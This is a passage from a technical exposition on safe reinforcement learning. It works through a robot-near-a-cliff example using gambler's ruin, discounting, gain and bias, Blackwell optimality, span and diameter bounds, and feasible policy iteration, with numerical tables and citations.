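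If the agent doesn't know δ, it can average the survival probability over a range of possible hazard rates, as *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) does. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the probability of surviving for a time t is 1/(1+kt) instead of exp(−kt). With a mean rate of 0.01 and a return trip of 100 steps, that is 50% instead of 37%. Survival probability is convex in the hazard rate as well as in time, so Jensen's inequality applies again, and a calculation with the mean rate is cautious because it underestimates survival. This requires the mean rate to be right, and an agent that has never seen a catastrophe has little evidence about it.

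The expectation E[(1−δ)^τ] also limits how much the hazard can change anything else about the agent's future. Imagine running the same policy in two worlds, one with the hazard and one without, and using the same random draws in both. At each step outside C, a separate draw decides with probability δ whether a catastrophe interferes in the hazardous world. Until that happens, the two histories are identical. Provided that the agent stays in C once it has returned and no catastrophe can strike there, the histories differ with probability at most

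1 − E[(1−δ)^τ] ≤ 1 − (1−δ)^T ≤ δT.

The probability of any event therefore differs between the two worlds by at most this amount. Statisticians call the largest such difference the total variation distance. Another proof compares each world with the hazardous world given that no catastrophe has occurred, then adds the two differences. This gives a bound that is twice as large but scales the same way. With T = 10 and δ = 0.001, the probability of any event differs between the two worlds by at most 0.00996, and so does any normalised value, since it lies between 0 and 1.

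The bound is the same whether the catastrophe destroys the agent, moves it somewhere else or even helps it, as long as it occurs with probability δ per step. This helps in proving regret bounds for learning to avert a catastrophe, because an agent can first reason about the simpler world without the hazard and then accept a loss of about δT for the simplification. If the agent later leaves C again, it is exposed to the hazard again, so T must count all the steps it spends outside C.

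### How quickly does the risk fall with distance?

To see how the danger changes with distance from U, which neither p nor δ shows, we can replace the ice and gravel with a slippery slope. On cells 1 to 4, the robot cannot stand still and tries to walk away from the edge. Each step takes it one cell further away with probability 0.9 and one cell closer with probability 0.1. From cell 5 onwards, the ground is firm and the robot earns 1 per step, so C begins at cell 5.

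This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler repeatedly bets one coin and stops when broke or when a target sum is reached. Let a be the probability of a step away from the edge, b = 1 − a the probability of a step towards it, and f(d) the probability of falling from distance d. Averaging over the next step gives f(d) = a·f(d+1) + b·f(d−1), which rearranges to

f(d) − f(d+1) = (b/a)·(f(d−1) − f(d)).

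Each cell thus lowers the risk by b/a times as much as the cell before it. Since f is 1 at the edge and 0 at the distance N where safety begins, adding up these reductions gives, with r = b/a,

f(d) = (r^d − r^N)/(1 − r^N).

If a = b, all the reductions are equal and f(d) = 1 − d/N. For N = 5 and γ = 0.99, the exact figures are:

| Distance from edge | Risk of falling, a = 0.9 | Normalised drop, a = 0.9 | Risk of falling, a = 0.5 | Normalised drop, a = 0.5 |
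|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 0.152 | 80% | 0.815 |
| 2 | 1.23% | 0.048 | 60% | 0.627 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.026 | 40% | 0.431 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.013 | 20% | 0.223 |

With a = 0.9, each further cell divides the risk by about nine, and from cell 2 on, most of the loss comes from time. On the fair walk, with a = 0.5, the risk falls only linearly and accounts for most of the loss in every cell. From cell 4, the robot falls about once in 7,400 attempts when a = 0.9 and once in five when a = 0.5. All four cells still lie outside the safe set S on both slopes, because the deletion procedure doesn't depend on how likely a slide is.

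The difference grows when safety is far away. The lecture notes *Interesting problems* work out the limit in which there is no upper target. A walk that tends away from the edge may never fall, and its risk of falling is r^d. A walk that is fair or tends towards the edge is certain to fall from any distance.

For a walk that tends away from U, r^d is also an upper limit on the risk when safety is at a finite distance, so the width of the dangerous strip beside U doesn't depend on the size of the region. To bring the risk below 0.1%, the robot needs to be at least 4 cells from the edge if a = 0.9, 18 cells if a = 0.6, and 173 cells if a = 0.51. On the fair walk, it needs to have covered 99.9% of the way to safety. The risk is therefore confined to a thin strip only if the policy makes progress on average, and the strip widens quickly as that average progress shrinks.

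The loss from time is not confined to such a strip, because it depends on the distance to C. With a = 0.51 and safety at cell 1,000, a robot at cell 173 is almost certain to get back, but it needs about 41,000 steps. An agent with an effective horizon of 1,000 steps would lose nearly all the value. In the fair walk, both the risk of falling and the loss from time are large. A robot that starts halfway between an edge and a safe area 100 cells apart falls half the time, and its successful returns take 2,500 steps on average.

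In a deterministic system the strip can have a sharp boundary. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. The driver can prevent a collision until the car is too close to stop. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s and 100 m to stop from 40 m/s, so the width of the strip depends on the speed. Thomas and colleagues assume that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within some fixed number of steps H. From that point the agent can collect a normalised value of at most 1 − γ^H, which is 0.096 for H = 10 and γ = 0.99. It therefore loses almost all of the available value, whereas an agent just outside the strip loses only the time it needs to get away.

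Their assumption excludes systems in which failure is certain but can take arbitrarily long. The fair walk without a safe area is the random counterpart of such a system. The robot is sure to fall, but the expected time until it does is infinite, and the reward it can still collect depends on how long it can delay the fall.

Gambler's ruin also shows that T′ reveals little about risk. *Conditional Gambler's Ruin Problem with Arbitrary Winning and Losing Probabilities with Applications* recounts a 1977 proof by Beyer and Waterman that the time to a given outcome has the same distribution if the probabilities of winning and losing are swapped. From cell 1, successful returns take 4.69 steps on average whether a is 0.9 or 0.1, but the robot succeeds 89% of the time in the first case and about once in 7,400 attempts in the second. Every successful path from cell 1 has exactly four more steps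 away from the edge than towards it, so swapping the probabilities multiplies the probability of each such path by the same factor and leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. Data on successful returns alone therefore cannot distinguish a fairly safe slope from one where the robot almost always fails.

### One number for arrival and speed

A designer who wants a good return policy has to weigh p against T′. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) combines the two in a discounted safe-arrival value. This is the expectation of β^τ over all runs, with a run counting as 0 if it fails before reaching a certified region. The discount factor β is used only to train the backup policy, which steers a vehicle into that region. The value equals (1−p) times the average of β^τ over successful runs. When β = γ, it is the E[γ^τ] in the bound above, so the policy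 with the highest safe-arrival value also gives the highest lower bound on V\*(s) that this argument can provide.

Yun and colleagues prove their results on optimal behaviour for deterministic systems, where a policy that arrives safely after n steps has value β^n and one that fails has value 0. Any success therefore has a higher value than any failure, and a faster success has a higher value than a slower one, whatever β is. In a simulation of a quadrotor below a ceiling, the trained policy could recover from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for a hand-designed backup policy.

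They note that the definition extends to random dynamics, but the ranking doesn't carry over. At β = 0.99, a certain return in ten steps has a value of 0.904, and so does a one-step return that fails 8.65% of the time. For the robot on cell 3:

| β | Launcher, 5% risk | Walk, no risk | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.590 | launcher |
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 0.951 | walk |

The preference changes at β ≈ 0.987. A policy that saves k steps but adds a failure probability p to an otherwise certain return has the higher value whenever β^k is less than 1 − p. At β = 0.99, each step saved offsets about one percentage point of risk when the delay is short. Over long distances, this trade-off makes no sense for a safety system, because a one-step gamble that fails 60% of the time has a higher value (0.396) than a safe route of 100 steps (0.366).

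This is a mistake for a backup policy, which exists to keep the agent out of U, but not for an agent whose only aim is discounted reward, because that objective gives the future so little weight.

*Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) shows that the discounted value is never higher than the true probability of safe arrival, so a value of 0.9 guarantees a probability of at least 90%. The value approaches the true probability as β approaches 1, but how close β must be to 1 depends on the starting state. To certify a 90% chance of return when return is actually certain, β must be at least about 0.9895 from ten steps away and 0.9999 from a thousand.

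In an unbounded region there may be no single β that works everywhere. Xue and Ong (2026), in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, prove that a common β below 1 exists if the set of starting states is closed and bounded and the true probability exceeds the required level at each of them. They also assume that the next state varies continuously with the current one and that the safe and target sets are open. The proof doesn't give a value of β to use in training.

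Choosing β = 1 would remove the trade-off, but the repeated updates that learning algorithms use to solve their equations would no longer be guaranteed to converge to a single answer. This is why *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces a discount factor. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can instead use the two-stage rule from the literature on dead ends, which first finds the highest achievable probability of return and then minimises T′ among the policies that attain it. On cell 3, this rule selects the walk. But it would also accept a detour of a million steps to remove a one-in-a-billion risk.

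## What remains of the loss for an agent that values the distant future?

As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the normalised loss on cell 3 of the robot's line shrinks towards zero, while the loss on the gravel of cell 2 converges to 0.1. Every finite MDP has this split between losses that vanish in the limit and losses that remain, and two numbers for each state, the gain and the bias, describe it.

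### Gain and bias

Fix a policy and a starting state s. The gain g(s) is the average reward per step that the policy earns in the long run. The bias h(s) is the expected total, over all steps, of the reward minus the gain. It measures the lasting head start that the starting state gives, or the handicap if it is negative. (If rewards cycle forever, this total keeps oscillating, and h(s) is its long-run average.) The discounted value of the policy is then

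V(s) = g(s)/(1−γ) + h(s) + e(s, γ),

where e(s, γ) tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. A steady reward of g(s) per step is worth g(s)/(1−γ), and the deviations from it add up to h(s) once discounting hardly reduces them. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) credits this form to a theorem that the mathematician David Blackwell published in 1962. For the robot, with γ = 0.99:

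| Cell | Gain | Bias | g/(1−γ) + h | V\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | −5 | 95 | 95.10 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | 84.6 | 84.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bias of cell 2 is −5.4 because nine robots in ten each miss six steps of charging. The tenth robot's loss appears in the gain.

The expansion doesn't bound e(s, γ) at a given γ. *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (Boone, 2023) proves a cruder bound that holds for every γ. V(s) differs from g(s)/(1−γ) by at most the span of the bias (its largest value minus its smallest). The proof is short if we treat discounting as a process that stops with probability 1−γ after each step. Over any fixed number of steps t, the expected total reward differs from t·g(s) by at most the span. V(s) is the average of these totals over a random lifetime with mean 1/(1−γ), so it differs from g(s)/(1−γ) by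 at most the span as well.

The expansion so far is for one fixed policy, whereas V\* is the value of whichever policy is best at the current γ. It carries over to V\* because a single policy, called Blackwell-optimal, is optimal for all γ close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) restates Blackwell's theorem that every finite MDP has such a policy. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) recall the reason in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies either coincide everywhere or cross only finitely many times. Since there are finitely many policies, there is a last crossing, after which their ranking never changes.

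Now let g and h be the gain and bias of a Blackwell-optimal policy, and let x be the state of C with the lowest value for γ near 1. Subtracting the two expansions gives

value drop at s = (g(x) − g(s))/(1−γ) + (h(x) − h(s)) + a vanishing term.

If the agent can return from s to C with certainty, its best gain at s is at least the lowest gain in C, so the first term isn't positive. The remaining loss is at most the difference in bias, which is a fixed amount of total reward. As a share of the available value, it is about 1−γ times that difference, so it vanishes as γ approaches 1. If s is a trap, g(s) is lower than g(x), so the total loss grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and the normalised loss tends to g(x) − g(s).

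A detour of k steps therefore reduces expected value by about as much as a probability p of losing everything when the effective horizon is k/p steps. For a one-step detour and a one-in-a-thousand risk, that horizon is 1,000 steps.

### Which actions preserve long-run value?

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses the limit of v(s) as γ approaches 1 to define what a harmless action is. This limit, the zeroth-order value V⁰(s), equals the best gain obtainable from s. An action preserves value if the expected V⁰ of the next state is as high as V⁰(s). Any other action destroys some long-run value, which is Kosoy's formal version of entering a trap. On the robot's line, with the launcher added to cell 3:

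| Cell | V⁰ | Actions that preserve value | Actions that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | stay, right | left (0.9), launcher (0.95) |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | stay (0.81), left (0) |
| 1 | 0 | all | none |

The numbers in brackets are the expected V⁰ after the action. On the gravel, only an immediate attempt to leave preserves value, because each further step there reduces the robot's remaining chance by a tenth. On cell 1, every action preserves value because none is left to lose.

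Preserving value is a different requirement from avoiding U with certainty. Suppose cell 5 has a one-way door into a room without a charger. The room belongs to the safe set S, so hard avoidance allows the robot to enter, but entering drops V⁰ from 1 to 0. Suppose instead that a wall blocks the walk from cell 3 and only the launcher reaches the charging area. V⁰(3) is then 0.95, and using the launcher preserves value, but hard avoidance forbids it.

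An agent can also preserve value at every step and still earn nothing. Each extra step the robot stays on cell 3 loses no value in the limit, so a robot that stays there forever never takes a value-destroying action. In a milder case, the robot leaves cell 3 with probability 0.01 per step. It takes 100 steps on average to leave, so its bias is −104, compared with −5 for a robot that leaves immediately. Both robots have a gain of 1, so maximising the gain alone doesn't distinguish them. A Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest bias among policies with the highest gain, so the slow robot's policy isn't Blackwell-optimal.

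### How patient must the agent be?

On cell 3, the robot switches from the launcher to the walk at γ ≈ 0.987, an effective horizon of about 78 steps, and its best policy does not change at longer horizons. The rule of thumb above gives nearly the same figure, since the launcher saves four steps at a risk of 0.05 and 4/0.05 = 80. If the launcher failed once in a million uses, the robot would prefer to walk only at horizons longer than about four million steps.

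Such thresholds can be enormous even in tiny MDPs, as in an example by Allamigeon and colleagues, whose rewards are rescaled here to lie between 0 and 1. An agent at home can rest for a reward of 1/2 per step or set out on an expedition, which gives a reward of 0 on that step. The expedition has six stages, each of which succeeds with probability 1/10, and any failure sends the agent home. The agent receives 1/2 per step at the five places along the way and 1 per step forever once it reaches the end.

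Each attempt lowers the total reward by 1/2 and has a one-in-a-million chance of success. Since success permanently raises the reward by 1/2 per step, an attempt is worthwhile only if the effective horizon exceeds about a million steps. This MDP has seven states, and each further stage would multiply the threshold by ten. Allamigeon and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the threshold, which is about 280 million steps for seven states with these rewards and probabilities in multiples of 1/10. The true worst case lies between the two figures, and they describe closing this gap as an important open problem.

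The gain at home is 1, because an agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed, so home is not a trap. The bias at home is about −1.06 million, so the loss there is bounded but amounts to about a million steps of reward. At the threshold, setting out and resting are equally good, so the normalised value at home is 1/2, half its limit.

Boone gives a general estimate of how long the effective horizon must be before every optimal policy of the discounted problem also has the highest gain. For each policy of lower gain, the estimate divides the sum of that policy's bias span and the best policy's by the difference in gain, then takes the largest ratio over all such policies and states. For the expedition, the estimate is 2.3 million steps, while the true threshold is one million. Boone also gives an example where the estimate equals the true threshold, in which one option gives slightly less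 reward per step but adds a one-off bonus. Computing the estimate generally requires checking every inferior policy, so it is more useful for explaining the threshold than for predicting it.

With infinitely many states, there may be no threshold for γ above which a single policy stays optimal. Suppose a robot can inspect a bridge before crossing it, each inspection takes one unpaid step, and n inspections reduce the risk of a fatal collapse to 2^(−n). After crossing, the robot earns 1 per step. The best number of inspections is 6 at γ = 0.99 and 9 at γ = 0.999, and it keeps growing as γ approaches 1. An agent that cared only about its long-run average reward would always gain from one more inspection, but if it always made one more, it would never cross.

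### How fast does value change with patience?

For γ above the Blackwell threshold, Kosoy defines t_M(γ) as the largest absolute value of the derivative dv(s)/dγ over all states and all discount factors between γ and 1. The normalised value of a state at γ then differs from its limit V⁰(s) by at most (1−γ)·t_M(γ), because a function whose derivative never exceeds t_M(γ) in absolute value can change by at most that much over an interval of length 1−γ.

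This bounds the loss from a mistake that preserves value. Before the mistake, v is at most V⁰(s) + (1−γ)t_M. Afterwards, the expected v is at least V⁰(s) − (1−γ)t_M, since the action left the expected V⁰ unchanged. Counting the step the action takes, the agent loses at most (1−γ)(2t_M + 1). Kosoy summarises the loss as approximately (1−γ)t_M, without the factor of 2, which is accurate on the robot's line. The normalised value is γ⁵ on cell 3 and 0.9γ⁶ on cell 2, so the rates approach 5 and 5.4, and t_M is 5.4. A robot that pressed a wrong button in the charging area and landed on cell 3 would lose 0.049 at γ = 0.99, compared with 0.054 for (1−γ)t_M. At γ = 0.999 both figures are about ten times smaller.

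Kosoy notes that t_M is closely related to the span of the bias. Multiplying the expansion by 1−γ gives v(s) = g(s) + (1−γ)h(s) plus smaller terms, so as γ approaches 1, the derivative of v with respect to γ tends to −h(s) and t_M tends to the largest absolute value of the bias. Under the optimal policy, the bias averages to zero in the long run from any starting state, so it cannot be positive everywhere or negative everywhere. Its largest absolute value therefore lies between half the span and the full span.

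A process that forgets its starting state quickly has a small t_M. Suppose that after n steps, the optimal policy's distribution over states is within total variation distance F·λ^n of equilibrium, and let P be the longest period with which the process can cycle. Kosoy gives the bound t_M ≤ F(1+λ)/(1−λ) + P. For the earlier pair of states with rewards 1 and 0 and a switching probability of 0.1, F = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and P = 1, so the bound is 5.5. The true t_M is 2.5, half the bias span of 5.

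The expected return time T gives another bound, which is easier to use near an unsafe region. Consider a fixed policy that reaches C after τ steps, with an expected value of at most T from every state on the way, and suppose that inside C its normalised value changes with γ at a rate of at most t_C. With r_n for the reward at step n and x for the state in which the agent enters C,

v(s) = E[(1−γ)(r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(τ−1)r_(τ−1)) + γ^τ v(x)].

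Differentiating with respect to γ gives four kinds of terms:

- The rewards on the way contribute terms −γ^n·r_n, which add up to at most τ in size.
- They also contribute terms (1−γ)nγ^(n−1)·r_n. These add up to less than τ, because the weights (1−γ)γ^(n−1) sum to at most 1 and n is below τ.
- The delay before arrival contributes τγ^(τ−1)·v(x), which is at most τ.
- The value inside C contributes γ^τ·dv(x)/dγ, which is at most t_C in size.

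Adding these limits and averaging over τ shows that the rate outside C is at most 3T + t_C.

The factor of 3 comes from bounding the terms separately, and bounding them together removes it. For every γ, (1−γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)) + γ^τ equals 1, so its derivative is zero. The positive terms on the way therefore add up to at most 1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1), which is at most τ, and so do the negative ones in absolute value. Since the two sums have opposite signs, the size of their total is at most the larger of the two, and the rate is at most T + t_C. The multiple of T cannot be smaller, because a fixed walk of T steps without reward to a place where the reward is always 1 has v = γ^T, and its rate approaches T as γ approaches 1.

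The argument requires only a limit on the rate once the agent arrives, not that C is good, so we can also stop counting time when the agent enters U, where v is 0 for every γ. From the gravel, the robot reaches the charging area after six steps with probability 0.9, or the foot of the cliff after two steps with probability 0.1. The expected time is therefore 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6, which gives a bound of 5.6, close to the true rate of 5.4. The expected return time from cell 2 is infinite, but t_M is finite because it leaves out the permanent loss already included in V⁰.

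### Span and diameter

The return-time bound also limits the span of the bias. Take an MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and let C consist of a single state x. The bound then reads V\*(x) − V\*(s) ≤ T, where T is the expected travel time from s to x under the fastest policy. The best gain is the same in every state of such an MDP, since the agent can always travel to wherever the gain is highest. The terms g/(1−γ) therefore cancel, and as γ approaches 1,

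h(x) − h(s) ≤ T ≤ D.

This holds for every pair of states, so the span of the optimal bias is at most the diameter D. In the other direction, Park and colleagues use a lemma from a 2020 paper by Wei and others to bound discounted values by the bias span. For any discount factor below 1, the discounted values of any two states differ by at most twice that span.

The span depends only on the trip from the worst state to the best one, while the diameter also depends on trips that no sensible agent would make. Suppose a wall seals off the gravel, so that the robot moves only on cells 3 to 10. The span is 5 and the diameter is 7. Suppose there is also a storeroom behind cell 10, which the robot can leave in one step but can enter only through a jammed door that opens once in a thousand attempts. The span stays at 5, but the diameter rises to 1,007 because the robot needs that many steps, on average,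 to get from cell 3 into the storeroom.

*Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) constructs a family of MDPs in which the difference between the diameter and the span grows exponentially with the number of states. With S₀ states, A₀ actions and an accuracy parameter ε, the diameter is S₀ − 1 + A₀^(S₀−1)/(16ε), while the span is at most S₀. For ten states, two actions and ε = 0.01, the diameter is 3,209 and the span is at most 10. The trip that makes the diameter so large is from the state with the highest bias to the one with the lowest.

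The diameter D can even be infinite while the span stays small. If the robot starts in an entrance hall that it can leave but never re-enter, no policy leads back to the hall, so D is infinite. Starting in the hall still delays the robot by only the few steps it needs to leave.

### What the two numbers say about learning

Span and diameter also determine how much data an agent needs to find a policy with nearly the highest gain. In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen settle this question up to constant factors for a learner with a simulator. The learner draws the same number of samples for each of N state–action pairs, estimates the transition probabilities and plans as if the estimates were exact. Let ε be the permitted shortfall in gain, φ the permitted probability of failure and H a known upper limit on the bias span. The learner needs a total number of samples of order

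N·H/ε² · log(N/φ).

The return-time argument explains why H appears here. The learner solves a discounted problem instead of the average-reward one, which changes normalised values by at most about (1−γ)H. To keep this change below ε, the learner needs an effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), of order H/ε. The general result for discounted problems requires about N/((1−γ)ε²) samples, ignoring the logarithm, for an error of ε in normalised value. At this horizon, that is N·H/ε³. But an error in a transition probability does little harm if the possible next states have similar values. Here the values differ by at most about H, rather than by the whole horizon, so one factor of the horizon can be replaced by H. This reduces the number of samples by a factor of 1/ε, which is a hundredfold at ε = 0.01.

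Zurek and Chen's other upper bound replaces H by D and applies to planning without discounting. The learner doesn't have to know D, whereas the method based on H requires H to choose its discount factor. Zurek and Chen note in their earlier plug-in paper that a learner cannot in general estimate the span to within a constant factor from a number of samples polynomial in N and the span. However, other algorithms come within logarithmic factors of the H-based method's sample size without requiring H.

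Zurek and Chen prove the matching lower bound by constructing MDPs with a diameter of order D in which any learner that fixes its sample sizes in advance needs at least order N·D/ε² · log(N/φ) samples. The span in these MDPs is also of order D, so neither upper bound can be improved by more than a constant factor. Earlier upper bounds contained extra logarithms of 1/ε. For learners that choose each sample based on earlier ones, the best lower bound Zurek and Chen list has log(1/φ) instead of log(N/φ).

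The constants are large, and Zurek and Chen did not try to optimise them. For the robot on the eight walled-off cells with three actions, ε = 0.1 and φ = 0.05, the guarantee based on H = 5 requires about 2.7 billion samples per state–action pair, and the one based on D = 7 requires 28 million. The first bound has the better order but is almost a hundred times larger here, and both are far too high for a corridor of eight cells. The results describe how the need for data grows, but they don't give a realistic estimate of how much a given robot needs.

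These bounds also exclude traps. The bound with D requires every state to be reachable from every other. The bound with H allows extra states like the entrance hall, as long as the agent eventually leaves them whatever it does. The robot's original line satisfies neither condition, because a robot at the foot of the cliff and a robot in the charging area can both stay where they are forever.

### When returns take longer as patience grows

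The claim that a recoverable detour costs a vanishing share of value holds for a fixed MDP. In practice, people often give an agent a longer horizon because its task or its surroundings have become larger, and then the return time grows as well. If γ approaches 1 while T stays fixed, the normalised loss 1 − γ^T tends to 0. If T grows while γ stays fixed, it tends to 1. When both change together, the result depends on their relative speed. With T = c/(1−γ), the return takes a constant fraction or multiple c of the effective horizon, and

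1 − γ^T → 1 − e^(−c).

For c = 1, the limit is 63%, and even at c = 0.1 the agent loses 9.5% of the value however patient it becomes. The loss from a fixed walk without reward shows the contrast:

| γ | T = 10 | T = 1/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.634 |
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.632 |

A walk of fixed length gives the largest loss for a given mean length. If the agent instead has the same chance of returning at each step, the loss tends to c/(1+c), which is 50% for c = 1.

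Return time can grow with the square of distance. An agent that drifts at random between a wall and C, which are d cells apart, takes d² steps on average to get from the wall to C. If the horizon becomes ten times longer, the distance therefore has to grow only about threefold to keep c the same.

If a catastrophe can strike on the way back with probability δ per step, T must be short compared with both 1/δ and the effective horizon. Suppose δ = a(1−γ), where a is the ratio of the catastrophe probability to the probability that the process ends at each step under the stopping interpretation of discounting. With T = c/(1−γ), the bound on the normalised loss tends to 1 − e^(−c(1+a)) as γ → 1. For c = 0.1 and a = 5, this limit is 45%, compared with 9.5% without the risk of catastrophe.

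## How does the size of the safe region limit the best achievable value?

Permitting the agent to visit more states can lengthen the way back to the reference set C, but it never lowers the best value the agent can achieve. Suppose the agent can stay in a region R forever, meaning that every state in R has at least one action that leads only to states in R. The safe set S is the largest such region outside U. Let V_R(s) be the highest value that a policy can obtain from s while keeping the agent in R with certainty.

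### Enlarging the region

If R lies inside a larger region R′ that the agent can also stay in, then V_R(s) ≤ V_R′(s) for every s in R. Any policy that keeps the agent in R also keeps it in R′, so V_R′(s) is the maximum over those policies and possibly others.

The argument needs an extra step if one policy must be safe from every state of R′, because a policy designed for R may be unsafe elsewhere. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) combines the old policy on R with a policy that keeps the agent in R′ when it starts from any of the remaining states. An agent that starts in R never reaches the states where the policy has changed, so its value stays the same.

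The best achievable value can rise in jumps as the safe region grows. If the robot on the line may use only cells 3 to 7, its value at cell 3 is 0 because it can't reach the charging area. Allowing cell 8 as well raises the normalised value to 0.590 at γ = 0.9, and also allowing cells 9 and 10 doesn't raise it further.

The value drop, unlike the value itself, can get worse when the safe region grows. Suppose cells 8 to 10 give a reward of only 0.5 per step and a new cell 11 has a charger worth 1 per step. With access to cell 11, the robot's value at cell 3 rises from 2.95 to 5.10. But the lowest value in cells 8 to 10 rises from 5 to 8.65, so the value drop at cell 3 grows from 2.05 to 3.54. The robot's value rises everywhere, but it rises less at cell 3 because that cell is farther from the chargers.

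Yang and colleagues use monotonicity to design an algorithm, feasible policy iteration, for finite MDPs with deterministic moves. The feasible region of a policy is the set of states from which that policy never violates the constraints. Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

- Calculate the value of the current policy.
- Find its feasible region, for example by computing γ^N for each state, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. This number is 0 exactly where no violation ever happens.
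- Improve the policy. Inside the feasible region, choose the most valuable action among those that stay in the region. Outside it, choose the action that makes γ^N as small as possible.

The robot's line illustrates this if the gravel on cell 2 is replaced with ice that always leads to cell 1, so that nothing is random. The initial policy walks left on cells 3 to 6 and stands still on cells 7 to 10, so its feasible region is cells 7 to 10. In the improvement step, the policy switches to walking right, towards the chargers, on cell 7. It does the same on cell 6, because cell 7 carries no risk, and on cells 3 to 5, because walking right leads to the neighbour with the latest violation. After one round, the feasible region is the whole safe set and the policy is optimal.

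Yang and colleagues prove that the feasible region never shrinks between rounds. They also prove that after k rounds, the policy's shortfall from the best value within the initial feasible region is at most γ^k times the original shortfall. At γ = 0.99, this guarantees a hundredfold reduction only after 459 rounds. The guarantee covers only the states in the initial region, but one can reapply it from any later round, when the region is larger.

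They conclude that optimal reward requires the largest possible feasible region, but their proposition proves only that the largest region is sufficient. On the line, for example, the smaller region of cells 3 to 8 gives the robot the same value at cell 3 as the whole of S.

For continuous problems, Yang and colleagues replace the exact calculations with neural networks and treat a state as feasible if the estimate of γ^N is below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, a state that leads to a violation 230 steps later would count as feasible even if the estimate were perfect. The proofs don't cover these approximations, but in tests on four control tasks this version had no violations, while each of the four comparison methods violated the constraints on at least one task.

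### Detours and dead ends

Two regions of similar size can give very different values. Suppose twenty cells form a ring, with the robot on cell 0, a charger on cell 2 and γ = 0.9. The robot needs two steps to reach the charger, so its normalised value is 0.81. If cell 1 becomes forbidden, the robot must go the other way round, which takes 18 steps and reduces its value to 0.150. If cell 10 becomes forbidden as well, the region splits into two parts that separate the robot from the charger, and the value is 0, although 18 of the 20 cells are still safe. Forbidding cell 10 alone would have left the value at 0.81.

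When moves are deterministic, the number of states limits the length of a detour. If the region has N states and the agent can get from any of them to any other without leaving, the shortest route never visits a state twice, so it takes at most N − 1 steps. By the linear return-time bound, the value drop is then at most N − 1.

A winding corridor reaches this limit, but an open space stays far below it. In an open grid of 20 by 20 cells, the two farthest cells are 38 steps apart. Walls can turn the same grid into a single corridor of 209 cells, with its ends 208 steps apart. At γ = 0.99, a robot that must travel these distances before earning any reward loses 32% of the value in the open grid and 88% in the corridor.

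With random moves, the return time can grow exponentially with the number of states. Suppose that the agent must succeed ten times in a row to return, that each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, and that any failure sends it back to the start. Let e(n) be the expected number of steps to n successes in a row. Once the agent has n − 1 successes, it makes one more attempt, and half the time it has to begin again. Therefore

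e(n) = e(n−1) + 1 + e(n)/2,

which gives e(n) = 2e(n−1) + 2 = 2^(n+1) − 2. Ten successes take 2,046 steps on average, in a region of only eleven states. At γ = 0.99, the agent loses 96% of the value, compared with 10% if every attempt succeeded.

The return time can't grow faster than exponentially if the transition probabilities have a lower limit. Let p be the smallest nonzero transition probability in the region. In every state, the agent can choose an action that has probability at least p of bringing it one move closer to its target. It therefore arrives within N − 1 steps with probability at least p^(N−1). If it doesn't, it is still in the region and can try again, so

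T ≤ (N−1)/p^(N−1).

For the ten successes, this gives a bound of 10,240 steps, five times the true figure. Even at p = 1/2, each extra state roughly doubles the bound, so it has little practical use for larger regions.

The shape of the safe region also affects how much the agent's total reward varies from run to run. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) keep the rewards and transition probabilities fixed and change only which actions are safe. In one of their examples, this removes the only random transition that a safe policy could encounter. More generally, they prove that random transitions contribute at most B·w²/4 to the variance of the total reward, where B is the largest number of random transitions on any safe path through an episode and w is the largest difference in expected future reward between the possible outcomes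 of one transition. With B = 3 and w = 2, for example, the contribution is at most 3, however many states the region contains.

### Regions that the agent must eventually leave

Noise can make the safe set empty even where an agent survives for a long time. Suppose a robot walks on a strip between cliffs at cells 0 and L, and each step takes it left or right with probability 1/2 each, regardless of its action. The deletion procedure for finding S removes the two outermost cells, then the next two, and so on until none remain. Yet a robot that starts in the middle of a wide strip can collect a lot of reward before it falls.

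Let σ be the exit time, the number of steps until the agent enters U, and suppose it earns 1 per step until then. Its value is

E[1 + γ + … + γ^(σ−1)] = (1 − E[γ^σ])/(1−γ).

Jensen's inequality again states that E[γ^σ] is at least γ^E[σ]. This time the term has a minus sign, so the inequality gives an upper bound:

value ≤ (1 − γ^E[σ])/(1−γ).

Since no reward exceeds 1, the bound holds for any other rewards too. Inserting the longest mean exit time that any policy can achieve gives an upper limit on V\*(s).

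For the same average time, variation in when an agent returns to the safe region raises its expected value, while variation in when it leaves lowers it. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step until exit and 0 afterwards, leaving after exactly 5 steps gives a value of 4.10, while leaving after 2 or 8 steps with equal probability gives 3.80.

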